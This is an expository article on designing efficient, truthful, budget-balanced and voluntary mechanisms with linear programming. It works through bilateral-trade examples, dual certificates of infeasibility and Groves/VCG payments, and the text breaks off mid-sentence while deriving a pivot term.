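# Designing efficient, truthful, budget-balanced and voluntary mechanisms by linear programming

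## Mechanisms, private information and linear programs

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set rules for a group decision when the participants know things that the organiser does not. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, nor does a town council know how much each household wants a bridge. Both have to ask, and the answers will depend on how the organiser uses them. A mechanism is a rule that turns the answers into a decision and a set of payments. People commonly want it to meet four conditions: the decision should have the greatest total value to the participants, nobody should gain by lying, the payments should sum to zero, and nobody should lose by taking part. If each participant has only finitely many possible preferences, these conditions become linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method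 of optimisation, can then find a mechanism that meets them or prove that none exists.

### Why asking outright invites lies

A seller owns an object that a buyer might want. The seller's cost of giving it up, $c$, and the buyer's value for it, $v$, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each side knows only its own number. Whenever $v$ exceeds $c$, a trade creates a gain of $v-c$ for them to share. The obvious rule is to ask both for their numbers and, if the buyer's is higher, let them trade at the price halfway between the two.

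Each answer also affects the price, so a trader can gain by lying. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.90 and the seller is honest. An honest buyer gains 0.2025 on average. A buyer who claims 0.60 instead loses the trades with sellers whose costs lie between 0.60 and 0.90, but pays less in all the others, and the average gain rises to 0.27. Sellers have the same reason to exaggerate their costs, so the buyer should not assume the seller is honest.

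Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, cite an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson had worked out, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A seller with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac14$, and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac1{12}$. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter. For example, a buyer with value 0.60 and a seller with cost 0.40 could both gain from a trade at 0.50, but the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they do not trade.

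### Agents, types and payments

In the general model, an agent is a participant who holds private information and reports it, and the mediator is the party that runs the mechanism, makes the decision and collects or pays out money. An agent's private information is called its type, which determines how much the agent values each possible decision. In the example, the buyer's type is $v$ and the seller's is $c$.

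*Achieving PAC Guarantees in Mechanism Design through Multi-Armed Bandits* (Osogami, Kinoshita and Wasserkrug, 2024) sets out the finite version, which linear programming needs. There are $n$ agents, a finite set $D$ of decisions, and a finite set $T_i$ of types for each agent $i$. The buyer and seller fit this version if they round their numbers, for example to the nearest cent. A type profile $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$ lists one type for each agent, and $t_{-i}$ omits agent $i$'s type. Nature draws the profile from the common prior, a probability distribution that the mediator and all the agents know. Each agent also sees its own type before it acts. Types may be independent under the prior, as with the buyer and seller, or correlated, as when two oil companies have surveyed the same field. Some later results hold only in the independent case.

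The mechanism consists of a decision rule $\varphi$, which picks a decision $\varphi(r)$ for every report profile $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, and a payment rule, which sets the amount $\tau_i(r)$ that agent $i$ pays to the mediator. A negative payment means the agent receives money. If the buyer pays the seller 0.50, the buyer's payment is 0.50 and the seller's is −0.50.

An agent of type $t_i$ ends up with the utility

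$$u_i(r;t_i)=v_i(\varphi(r);t_i)-\tau_i(r),$$

where $v_i(d;t_i)$ is the value of decision $d$ to that agent. Economists call utility of this form, value minus payment, quasi-linear. It makes a unit of money worth the same to every agent whatever the decision, so a payment moves utility from one party to another without changing the total. That is why the sum of the values, with the payments left out, can serve as the measure of a good decision.

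This is a strong assumption. Conitzer and Sandholm call it "quite unrealistic" in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2014, first presented in 2002). It requires each agent to be risk-neutral, to be indifferent to what happens to its friends and enemies, and to value money equally under every outcome. The assumption is easier to accept for firms that trade often and in small amounts than for a household bidding on its only home.

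### The revelation principle

A mediator can ask agents for their types, but it could also hold several rounds of bidding or let the two sides haggle. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search over all these games. For any equilibrium of any game, there is a direct mechanism, meaning one that only asks each agent for its type, in which honesty is an equilibrium and produces the same outcomes.

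The proof constructs a mechanism that Conitzer and Sandholm describe as an interface layer between the agents and the original game. Each agent reports a type to the layer, which then plays the equilibrium strategy for that type on the agent's behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the layer, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which contradicts the premise that it was in equilibrium.

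Myerson and Satterthwaite write out the direct mechanism for the buyer and seller. The seller reports $c$, the buyer reports $v$, and they trade at a price of $(c+v+0.5)/3$ if $v-c$ is at least a quarter. With a cost of 0.30 and a value of 0.90, the seller in the old game asks 0.45 and the buyer offers about 0.68, so the price is about 0.57. The direct mechanism gives the same price from honest reports. It doesn't recover any of the lost trades, because the shading that the agents used to do is now built into the rules.

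So to prove that no mechanism can do a certain thing, it is enough to rule out the direct and truthful ones. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, calls the principle a "testing device" for this reason, and notes that it holds for dominant strategies (choices that are best whatever the others do) as well as for equilibria in which each participant's choice is best on average.

The revelation principle has limits as a guide to practice. Lecture slides from Ohio State University list two assumptions behind it: the mediator can commit to the rules even after learning everyone's type, and direct mechanisms are feasible and cost nothing to run. The first is demanding because a mediator who has just heard that the buyer's value is 0.90 will be tempted to charge 0.89, and a buyer who foresees this will not be honest. Honesty is also only one equilibrium of the direct mechanism. There may be others,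 and Holmstrom points out that a designer who wants a single equilibrium may need a more general mechanism.

### The four requirements and their grades

The first requirement is efficiency. A decision rule is efficient if at every type profile it picks a decision that maximises the sum of the agents' values. With one buyer and one seller, this requires trade whenever $v>c$. The direct mechanism with the quarter-point gap is inefficient because the seller keeps the object when the value is 0.60 and the cost is 0.40.

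A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if reporting honestly is best for each agent whatever the others report. It is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if reporting honestly is best for each agent on average over the others' types, assuming the others report honestly. DSIC implies BIC, because a report that is best in every case is also best on average.

A BIC mechanism need not be DSIC, and the buyer-seller mechanism is an example. It is BIC by construction, but a buyer with value 0.90 who learned that the seller had reported 0.30 would report 0.55, the lowest number that still secures the trade, and pay 0.45 instead of 0.57. DSIC is attractive because such knowledge gives an agent no reason to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm add that DSIC works without a commonly known prior and even if the other agents behave irrationally. BIC has neither advantage.

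Individual rationality (IR) requires that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. By convention, staying out has utility zero, though Osogami and colleagues also allow a different threshold for each type. Versions of IR differ in when the comparison has to hold. Ex post IR requires it at every profile, after all types are known. Interim IR requires it on average for each agent who knows their own type but not the others'. Ex ante IR requires it only on average before anyone knows a type, which would suit partners who sign a binding contract years ahead. Myerson and Satterthwaite use interim IR because their traders know their own valuations when they decide whether to bargain. Under interim IR, an agent may regret having taken part. In a payment rule from one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's proofs, the buyer pays even when the seller keeps the object, and he accepts this because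 his average gain is never negative.

The last requirement concerns the mediator's budget. Under strong budget balance, the payments sum to zero, so money only moves among the agents. Under weak budget balance, the sum is zero or more, so the mediator never has to put money in but may keep some. Either condition can apply at every report profile or only on average over the prior.

| Requirement | Grade | Condition |
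|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | every profile | $\varphi(t)$ maximises $\sum_i v_i(d;t_i)$ over $d\in D$, for all $t$ |
| Honesty | DSIC | $u_i(t_i,r_{-i};t_i)\ge u_i(r_i,r_{-i};t_i)$ for all $i,t_i,r_i,r_{-i}$ |
| | BIC | $E[u_i(t_i,t_{-i};t_i)\mid t_i]\ge E[u_i(r_i,t_{-i};t_i)\mid t_i]$ for all $i,t_i,r_i$ |
| Participation | ex post IR | $u_i(t;t_i)\ge 0$ for all $i,t$ |
| | interim IR | $E[u_i(t;t_i)\mid t_i]\ge 0$ for all $i,t_i$ |
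| | ex ante IR | $E[u_i(t;t_i)]\ge 0$ for all $i$ |
| Budget | strong, every report | $\sum_i\tau_i(t)=0$ for all $t$ |
| | strong, on average | $E[\sum_i\tau_i(t)]=0$ |
| | weak, every report | $\sum_i\tau_i(t)\ge 0$ for all $t$ |
| | weak, on average | $E[\sum_i\tau_i(t)]\ge 0$ |

Authors mix the grades freely. For example, *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines BIC with interim IR and has the planner give all of the buyers' money to the seller, which balances the budget at every report. The main theorems depend on the choice of grade. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Groves payments make the efficient decision DSIC but in general do not balance the budget, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no mechanism can meet all four requirements for a buyer and seller like the two above, even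 if DSIC is weakened to BIC.

The phrase "strong budget balance" has different meanings in different papers. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, requires the payments to sum to zero at every type profile. (He also counts payments in the opposite direction, as money to the agent.) Osogami and colleagues require the sum to be zero only in expectation, which they say is weaker than the usual guarantee in work on auctions.

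A mediator whose budget balances only on average can still lose money. If two profiles are equally likely, and the mediator collects 10 at one and pays out 10 at the other, it needs a reserve of 10 before it starts, and a run of bad draws could cost it several times that. Osogami and colleagues defend balancing the budget on average when the mediator and agents are risk-neutral. This is reasonable for a platform that runs the same mechanism thousands of times, but much less so for a sale that happens once.

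### Linear programs and certificates

Once the decision rule is fixed, every honesty, participation and budget condition in the table requires a weighted sum of payments to be equal to, at least or at most some number. These conditions are linear in the payments, so we can use linear programming to look for payments that satisfy them.

A linear program is a problem of choosing numbers, called variables, to minimize or maximize a weighted sum of them, called the objective. The choice is subject to constraints, each of which requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at most, at least or equal to a constant. A choice that satisfies every constraint is feasible. If none exists, the program is infeasible.

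TTIC's *Convex Optimization Notes*, from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, give an example with two variables. A graduate student spends $x_1$ hours on research and $x_2$ hours on courses. An hour of research work yields 2 units of research progress and 1 of course preparation, and an hour of course work yields 1 and 2. The week must deliver at least 6 units of progress and 9 of preparation. An hour of research costs 5 units of strain and an hour of course work costs 4, so the problem is

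$$\text{minimise } 5x_1+4x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2x_1+x_2\ge 6,\quad x_1+2x_2\ge 9,\quad x_1,x_2\ge 0.$$

One hour of research and four of course work meet both requirements, at a strain of 21. Doubling the first requirement and adding the second gives $5x_1+4x_2\ge 21$, which every feasible week must satisfy. The left side is the strain, so the student knows, without checking the alternatives, that no feasible week has a strain below 21.

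The weights 2 and 1 were no lucky guess. Finding the best weights is a linear program too, the dual of the first. Give the two requirements weights $y_1,y_2\ge 0$. The weighted sum is a valid lower bound on the strain as long as its coefficients do not exceed those in the objective, so the dual is

$$\text{maximise } 6y_1+9y_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2y_1+y_2\le 5,\quad y_1+2y_2\le 4,\quad y_1,y_2\ge 0.$$

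Any feasible weights give a bound on the original program's best value (weak duality). If that program is feasible and its best value is finite, the best weights give a bound equal to that value (strong duality). Each weight is also a shadow price, the rate at which the best value changes as the corresponding requirement is tightened slightly. For example, raising the research requirement from 6 to 7 raises the least possible strain from 21 to 23, because the weight on that requirement is 2. In a program for mechanisms, the weights likewise measure how much a slightly stricter demand would change the best value.

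Weights can also prove that a program has no solution. Suppose the student may work at most 4 hours in total, which is the same as $-x_1-x_2\ge -4$. Adding the two requirements gives $3x_1+3x_2\ge 15$, and adding three times the new constraint then gives $0\ge 3$. A week that satisfied all three constraints would have to satisfy this false inequality too, so no such week exists, and the weights 1, 1 and 3 are a certificate of infeasibility. With a limit of 5 hours, the same weights give $0\ge 0$, and the week of one hour and four is feasible again.

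Such a certificate always exists when a system of linear inequalities has no solution. This is Farkas' lemma, and *Separation as a proof system* (Farina, 2025) derives it from the geometric fact that a plane can separate a point from a convex cone that does not contain it. The weights on inequalities must not be negative, since a negative weight would reverse the inequality, but the weight on an equation, such as strong budget balance, may have either sign. Finding the weights may take a computer, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. According to notes from Carleton University, a third party can do this without solving the system again. In mechanism design, the constraints concern honesty, participation and the budget, so a certificate proves that no payment rule can satisfy them all for the given decision rule, types and prior.

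## Writing the four requirements as one linear program

A certificate of infeasibility applies to one decision rule, fixed in advance. A designer usually wants to choose the decisions and the payments together, and a linear program can do this too if the mediator may choose decisions at random. For each report profile $t$, the designer sets a probability $x(t,d)$ for each decision $d$ instead of naming a single decision. These probabilities and the payments $\tau_i(t)$ are the variables, while the agents' values and the common prior $P$ are known numbers.

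Conitzer and Sandholm introduced this approach in 2002. Their first program had decision probabilities and honesty constraints but no payments, so it had no budget either, and they left strong budget balance to future work. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Automated mechanism design*, went on to consider payments. Conitzer (2006), in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, wrote out a program with payments and participation constraints, and Conitzer later added exact balance at every report in his open problem. With payments counted as money from the agent to the mediator, the full program is

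$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_t P(t)\sum_d x(t,d)\sum_i v_i(d;t_i)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_d x(t,d)=1,\quad x(t,d)\ge 0 && \text{(lottery)}\\
& U_i(t_i,t_{-i};t_i)\ \ge\ U_i(t_i',t_{-i};t_i) && \text{(DSIC)}\\
& U_i(t_i,t_{-i};t_i)\ \ge\ 0 && \text{(ex post IR)}\\
& \sum_i \tau_i(t)=0 && \text{(strong budget balance)}
\end{aligned}
$$

for all profiles $t$, decisions $d$, agents $i$ and false reports $t_i'$. Here

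$$U_i(t';t_i)=\sum_d x(t',d)\,v_i(d;t_i)-\tau_i(t')$$

is the utility of an agent of type $t_i$ when the reports are $t'$, averaged over the mediator's lottery.

### What each line does

The lottery line ensures that the numbers $x(t,d)$ are probabilities. The honesty, participation and budget lines are DSIC, ex post IR and strong budget balance, respectively, with lotteries in place of fixed decisions. An outside option worth more than zero needs no new kind of constraint. Sandholm points out in the overview *Automated Mechanism Design* that adding a constant to all of a type's utilities doesn't change its choices, so the designer can always shift the value of the outside option to zero.

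Efficiency is the program's objective rather than a constraint. At each profile, the total value cannot exceed that of the best decision, so the program's optimum cannot exceed the average of these best totals, which is called the first best. If the optimum equals the first best, the mechanism is efficient at every profile that can occur, and all four requirements are compatible. If the optimum is lower, it is called the second best, and the solution gives the highest average total value that the other three requirements allow.

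Payments do not appear in the objective because they sum to zero. If the designer relaxes the budget constraint to $\sum_i\tau_i(t)\ge 0$, the objective depends on whether money the mediator keeps counts as a loss. Conitzer's variant counts it as a loss, so its objective is total value minus total payments.

A designer who insists on efficiency can also fix the efficient decisions and search only for payments. This program is smaller but may be infeasible, whereas the full program has a solution whenever some decision, such as leaving things as they are, is worth zero to everyone. If two decisions tie for the highest total value at some profile, fixing one of them may rule out payments that would have worked with the other.

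### Why the program is linear

Every term in the program is a variable multiplied by a known number. In the honesty constraint, for instance, the value $v_i(d;t_i)$ depends on the true type $t_i$ and is the same on both sides, so only the probabilities and payments change with the report.

The program uses the average payment as a variable so that it stays linear. If it used the price a buyer pays when trade takes place, the average payment would be that price times the probability of trade, a product of two variables. Sandholm notes that there is no reason to randomise over payments when the agents and the designer are risk neutral, since only the average matters to them. After solving the program, the mediator can turn averages back into prices. If a buyer's average payment is 0.4 and the probability of trade is 0.5, the mediator can charge 0.8 when trade happens and nothing otherwise.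 A buyer willing to pay 0.4 on average for a 0.5 chance of trade values the good at 0.8 or more, and so will not regret trading.

If the designer forbids lotteries, each $x(t,d)$ must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes a mixed integer program, which is often hard to solve. Lotteries can also raise the total value. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example without payments, in which the mediator chooses among decisions A, B and C. Agent 1 has two equally likely types. The first values the decisions at 1, 2 and 0, and the second at 8, 2 and 0. Agent 2 has one type, which values them at 0, 0 and 4.

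Choosing C for the first type and A for the second would give the highest total. But the first type would then claim to be the second, since it prefers A to C. Without lotteries, the best truthful rule chooses B for the first type and A for the second, which gives an average total of 5. With lotteries, the mediator can choose B or C with equal probability for the first type. Agent 1 then values the lottery at 1, the same as A, so it gains nothing by lying. This raises the average total to 5.5.

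Payments remove the remaining loss. If agent 1 pays agent 2 one unit whenever agent 1 reports the second type, the mediator can choose C for the first type and A for the second. The first type gets 0 from honesty and $1-1=0$ from lying, and the second type gets 7 from honesty and 0 from lying. The average total is 6, which is the first best. The budget balances, and nobody gets less than 0.

### How the Bayesian version differs

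For BIC the designer replaces the honesty line with

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,U_i(t_i,t_{-i};t_i)\ \ge\ \sum_{t_{-i}}P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,U_i(t_i',t_{-i};t_i)$$

for all $i$, $t_i$ and $t_i'$. The conditional probabilities are known numbers too, so the line is still linear, even when types are correlated. Both sides use the beliefs of the true type $t_i$, because lying about one's type does not change what one believes about the others. The same averaging turns ex post IR into interim IR.

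Each Bayesian constraint is a weighted average of DSIC constraints, so there are far fewer Bayesian constraints. The thesis gives the counts below for $n$ agents with $T$ types each and $m$ decisions. They leave out the budget, which adds one equation per profile. The honesty counts include the trivial comparison of a report with itself.

| Part of the program | Count | $n=2,\ T=10,\ m=2$ | $n=5,\ T=10,\ m=2$ |
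|---|---|---|---|
| Decision probabilities | $mT^n$ | 200 | 200,000 |
| Payments | $nT^n$ | 200 | 500,000 |
| DSIC constraints | $nT^{n+1}$ | 2,000 | 5,000,000 |
| BIC constraints | $nT^2$ | 200 | 500 |
| Ex post IR constraints | $nT^n$ | 200 | 500,000 |
| Interim IR constraints | $nT$ | 20 | 50 |
| Exact balance at every report | $T^n$ | 100 | 100,000 |

For a fixed number of agents, all of these counts are polynomial in the number of types and decisions, and so is the time needed to solve the program. The counts grow exponentially with the number of agents. Replacing DSIC with BIC greatly reduces the number of constraints but leaves the number of variables unchanged.

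Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*, write a Bayesian program for markets with many buyers, sellers and goods. They treat participation as a form of truthfulness by giving each agent an extra report that leads to no trade and no payment. Interim IR then requires only that no type prefers this report to reporting truthfully.

A solver can do better under BIC because it has more freedom, and Conitzer's thesis measures the difference with an example. Two agents are deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6. Agent 1 values it at 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise at 1. Agent 2 values it at 11 with probability 0.4 and otherwise at 2. The agents' payments must cover the cost, so the right-hand side of the budget constraint becomes 6 times the probability of building, which is still linear. The bridge is worth building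 unless both values are low.

Under DSIC and ex post IR, the best mechanism builds the bridge with probability only two thirds when agent 1's value is low and agent 2's is high. When agent 1 reports the high value, the mediator builds regardless of agent 2's report, so agent 2 must pay the same either way, and with a low value agent 2 will not pay more than 2. Agent 1 therefore pays 4 and gains 6. If agent 2's value is high, agent 1 could instead claim the low value and pay at most 1 if the bridge is built, for an expected gain of at least 9 times the probability of building. Truthful reporting is optimal for agent 1 only if that probability is at most $6/9$.

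Under BIC, agent 2 can pay different amounts in the two cases. The solver's mechanism charges agent 2 about 5.33 when both agents have high values and 2 when only agent 1 does, and it builds the bridge whenever it is worth building. The average net gain is 6.72, compared with 6.40 under DSIC.

### A trade with two types on each side

*How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* (Othman and Sandholm, 2009) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. A buyer values an object at 3 with probability $q$ and otherwise at 1. The seller's cost is 0 with probability $r$ and otherwise 2. (From here on, $r$ is a probability, not a report profile.) The two types are independent, and $q$ and $r$ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

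| | Seller's cost 0 | Seller's cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value 1 | trade, gain 1 | no trade |
| Buyer's value 3 | trade, gain 3 | trade, gain 1 |

No value equals a cost, so the table determines a unique efficient decision for each profile. Only the payments remain to be found, two for each profile and eight in all. The buyer pays $p(v,c)$ and the seller receives $s(v,c)$, so the seller's payment in the earlier notation is $-s(v,c)$.

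#### Dominant strategies

Suppose first that the designer wants DSIC, ex post IR and no deficit at any report. Five of the constraints are

$$
\begin{aligned}
1-p(1,0)&\ge 0 && \text{a buyer with value 1 does not lose by trading}\\
p(1,0)-p(3,0)&\ge 0 && \text{a buyer with value 3 does not gain by claiming 1}\\
p(3,0)-s(3,0)&\ge 0 && \text{the mediator does not lose money at }(3,0)\\
s(3,0)-s(3,2)&\ge 0 && \text{a seller with cost 0 does not gain by claiming 2}\\
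s(3,2)-2&\ge 0 && \text{a seller with cost 2 does not lose by trading.}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, the buyer faces a seller with cost 0 and gets the object with either report, so only the payments matter. The same is true of the seller in the fourth line, who faces a buyer with value 3. Adding the five lines cancels every payment and leaves $1-2\ge 0$, which is false, so the program is infeasible. The certificate is a weight of 1 on each of these five constraints and 0 on all the others.

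The requirements conflict at the profile $(3,0)$, where the gain from trade is 3. The buyer could report a value of 1 and pay at most 1, so truthful reporting must give the buyer a surplus of at least 2. The seller could report a cost of 2 and receive at least 2, so the seller also needs a surplus of at least 2. Together they need at least 4, which exceeds the available gain. This argument does not depend on $q$ or $r$, so the conflict remains under any prior in which all four types are possible. For other finite sets of values and costs, *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an efficient mechanism to satisfy DSIC and ex post IR.

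If the designer drops participation, the first and last lines disappear, and the remaining program has a simple solution. The buyer pays the seller 1.5 at each of the three efficient trades and nothing at $(1,2)$, so the budget balances exactly. At $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,2)$, a lie either changes neither the trade nor the price or cancels a trade that the liar wanted. At $(1,2)$, a buyer who lied would pay 1.5 for an object worth 1, and a seller who lied would receive 1.5 for an object that costs 2. The mechanism is therefore DSIC.

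However, the mechanism forces some types to trade at a loss. A buyer with value 1 loses 0.5 whenever the seller's cost is 0, and a seller with cost 2 loses 0.5 whenever the buyer's value is 3. Both types expect to lose even before they learn the other side's type, so interim IR fails along with ex post IR. Any fixed price between 1 and 2 is also DSIC, but the two losses always add up to 1, so changing the price only shifts the loss between buyer and seller. Ex ante IR can still hold. For example, when $q=r=\tfrac12$, each side gains 0.625 on average.

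#### Honesty on average

We now keep the participation requirement and weaken DSIC to BIC. Each agent then cares only about the average payment for its report. Let $B_1$ and $B_3$ be the average payments of a buyer who reports 1 or 3, and let $S_0$ and $S_2$ be the average receipts of a seller who reports 0 or 2.

A buyer with value 1 trades with probability $r$, so interim IR requires $B_1\le r$. A buyer with value 3 always trades, but would trade only with probability $r$ after claiming 1. Honesty therefore requires $3-B_3\ge 3r-B_1$, which gives $B_3\le 3-2r$. The most that the mediator can collect from the buyer on average is

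$$(1-q)\,r+q\,(3-2r)=r+3q-3qr.$$

A seller with cost 2 trades with probability $q$ and must receive $S_2\ge 2q$. A seller with cost 0 could claim that cost and receive $S_2$ at no expense, so $S_0\ge S_2\ge 2q$. The mediator must therefore pay the seller at least $2q$ on average. It can avoid an average loss only if $r+3q-3qr\ge 2q$, that is, if

$$q+r\ \ge\ 3qr.$$

This is again a dual certificate, with weight 1 on each of the two participation constraints and on the budget constraint, $q$ on the buyer's honesty constraint and $r$ on the seller's. These weights depend on the prior, unlike those under DSIC. When the condition fails, $3qr-q-r$ is the smallest average subsidy that makes efficient trade possible.

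The condition is also sufficient, even with the budget balanced exactly at every report. Let the buyer pay the seller 1 at $(1,0)$, 2 at $(3,2)$, nothing at $(1,2)$, and a price $b$, still to be chosen, at $(3,0)$. A buyer with value 3 gains $r(3-b)+(1-r)$ by honesty and $2r$ by claiming 1, so honesty requires $b\le 1/r$. A seller with cost 0 gains $(1-q)+qb$ by honesty and $2q$ by claiming 2, so honesty requires $b\ge 3-1/q$. Some $b$ meets both requirements exactly when

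$$3-\frac1q\ \le\ \frac1r,$$

and multiplying by $qr$ turns this into $q+r\ge 3qr$.

Since $1/r$ is more than 1 and $3-1/q$ is less than 2, the designer can always choose $b$ between 1 and 2. With such a $b$, a buyer with value 1 who claims 3 pays at least 1 for every purchase, and a seller with cost 2 who claims 0 never receives more than 2. Neither gains by lying. Nobody loses at any profile, so this mechanism satisfies ex post IR as well as interim IR.

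At $q=r=\tfrac12$ the price $b$ can be anything from 1 to 2. With $b=1.5$, the prices are 1 at $(1,0)$, 1.5 at $(3,0)$ and 2 at $(3,2)$, and the average gains are as follows.

| Type | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 1 | $\tfrac12(1-1)=0$ | $\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-2)=-0.75$ |
| Buyer, value 3 | $\tfrac12(3-1.5)+\tfrac12(3-2)=1.25$ | $\tfrac12(3-1)=1$ |
| Seller, cost 0 | $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(1.5)=1.25$ | $\tfrac12(2)=1$ |
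| Seller, cost 2 | $\tfrac12(2-2)=0$ | $\tfrac12(1-2)+\tfrac12(1.5-2)=-0.75$ |

Truthful reporting is best in every row and never gives a negative gain. The buyer pays what the seller receives at every profile, so the budget balances.

DSIC fails at $(3,0)$. A buyer with value 3 who knew that the seller's cost was 0 would claim 1 and pay 1 instead of 1.5. A seller with cost 0 who knew that the buyer's value was 3 would claim 2 and receive 2 instead of 1.5. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost reports truthfully because the cost might be 2, in which case claiming 1 would forfeit a purchase with a net gain of 1 to the buyer.

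The prices therefore depend on the prior. If $r$ rises to 0.8 while $q$ stays at one half, a buyer with value 3 gains 1.4 by being honest and 1.6 by claiming 1, so the old prices no longer work. The condition still holds, since 1.3 exceeds 1.2, and lowering the middle price to 1.2 makes honesty best again. A mediator who still believed the old value of $r$ would not know to lower the price.

#### How often efficient trade is possible

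If $q$ and $r$ are drawn uniformly from the unit square, the condition fails only when $q>\tfrac12$ and $r>q/(3q-1)$. The share of the square in which efficient trade is possible is

$$1-\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(1-\frac{q}{3q-1}\right)dq=\frac23+\frac{\ln 4}{9}\approx 0.821.$$

Othman and Sandholm drew 30,000 random points, solved the program at each, and reported that "approximately 85%" were feasible, compared with the derived figure of 82%. The sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. They may have rounded loosely. Their plot agrees with the derivation that the infeasible points are those where the buyer's value is probably high and the seller's cost probably low. In those cases the agents are almost sure to trade, so each risks little by misreporting to get a better price.

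Othman and Sandholm point out that the corner $q=r=1$ is an exception. There the buyer's value is certain to be 3 and the seller's cost 0, so any fixed price from 0 to 3 works. At $q=r=0.99$, however, the condition fails by a wide margin. Interim IR must hold for a type that occurs 1% of the time just as it must for any other, and the common types can imitate the rare one. Removing the rare types from the model removes the problem, so the answer depends on whether the designer includes them.

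*Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*, by Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen, derives the corresponding necessary and sufficient condition for any finite sets of values and costs. Othman and Sandholm also ran their program on larger examples and found that efficient trade was possible less often as the number of types grew.

#### Dominant strategies with a budget that balances on average

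Besides weakening honesty, we can avoid the contradiction by keeping DSIC and ex post IR but letting the mediator lose money at some reports, as long as it does not lose on average. For example, at $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,2)$, the buyer could pay 1, 1 and 3 respectively, and the seller could receive 0, 2 and 2. Each agent then faces a price that depends only on the other's report. The buyer can have the object for 1 if the seller reports 0 and for 3 if the seller reports 2. The seller can sell for 0 if the buyer reports 1 and for 2 if the buyer reports 3. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and neither agent loses by trading.

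The mediator gains 1 at $(1,0)$, loses 1 at $(3,0)$ and gains 1 at $(3,2)$, so its average surplus is

$$(1-q)\,r-qr+q\,(1-r)=q+r-3qr.$$

This is at least zero under the same condition as before. The gaps between the types make this possible. In the standard payment rule for efficient trade, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, so the mediator would lose 1, 3 and 1 on the three trades. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) notes that this rule is not the tightest with discrete types, and adjusts the payments for the gaps. As the types move closer together, the adjusted payments approach the standard ones and the slack from the gaps disappears.

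## Payments that make the efficient decision truthful

The standard payment rule for efficient trade, in which the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, is one case of a formula that works for any efficient decision rule $\varphi$. When the agents report $t$, agent $i$ pays

$$\tau_i(t)=h_i(t_{-i})-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(\varphi(t);t_j).$$

The mediator credits agent $i$ with the sum, which is the decision's reported value to the other agents. The pivot term $h_i$ can be any function of the others' reports alone. Economists call payments of this form Groves payments. Setting both pivot terms to zero gives the rule for trade.

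Groves payments are DSIC for a simple reason. If agent $i$ has type $t_i$ and reports $t_i'$, its utility is

$$v_i(\varphi(t_i',t_{-i});t_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(\varphi(t_i',t_{-i});t_j)-h_i(t_{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ cannot influence the last term. The other terms add up to the total value of the decision, calculated from agent $i$'s true type and the others' reports. If agent $i$ reports honestly, the mediator chooses the decision that maximises this total, so agent $i$ cannot gain by lying. This holds whether or not the others report truthfully.

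Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, trace these mechanisms, usually called VCG, to Vickrey (1961), Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973).

### Choosing the pivot term

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. The efficient decision is to give it to the first bidder. With pivot terms of zero, the first bidder pays nothing, and each of the others receives 10 because the decision is worth 10 to the rest of the group. The mediator therefore pays out 20 in total and collects nothing for the painting.

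Clarke's choice of pivot term is the highest total value that the other agents could have had if agent $i$'s wishes did not count:

$$h_i(t_{-i})=\max_d\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(d;t_j).$$

Each agent then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others.

| Bidder's value | Best total for the others | Their total under the decision | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

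This is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The first bidder values the painting at 10 and pays 7, for a gain of 3. Any other bid above 7 would give the same result, and a bidder who went below 7 would lose the painting. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to them.

Under Clarke's rule no agent ever receives money, so the mediator cannot lose any. But Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024), in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, note that the rule guarantees participation only if no agent can have a negative value for a decision. A seller has a negative value for trade because it means giving up the object. Suppose the seller's cost is 2 and the buyer's value is 3. Trade is efficient, and it is also the decision the buyer would choose if the seller's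 value were ignored, so the rule pays the seller nothing and the seller loses 2.

To find the best pivot term that keeps participation voluntary, write $W(t)$ for the total value of the efficient decision at $t$. An honest agent's utility under Groves payments is $W(t)-h_i(t_{-i})$. Ex post IR therefore requires $h_i(t_{-i})$ to be no more than $W(t_i',t_{-i})$ for every type $t_i'$ that the agent might have. The largest pivot term that passes is

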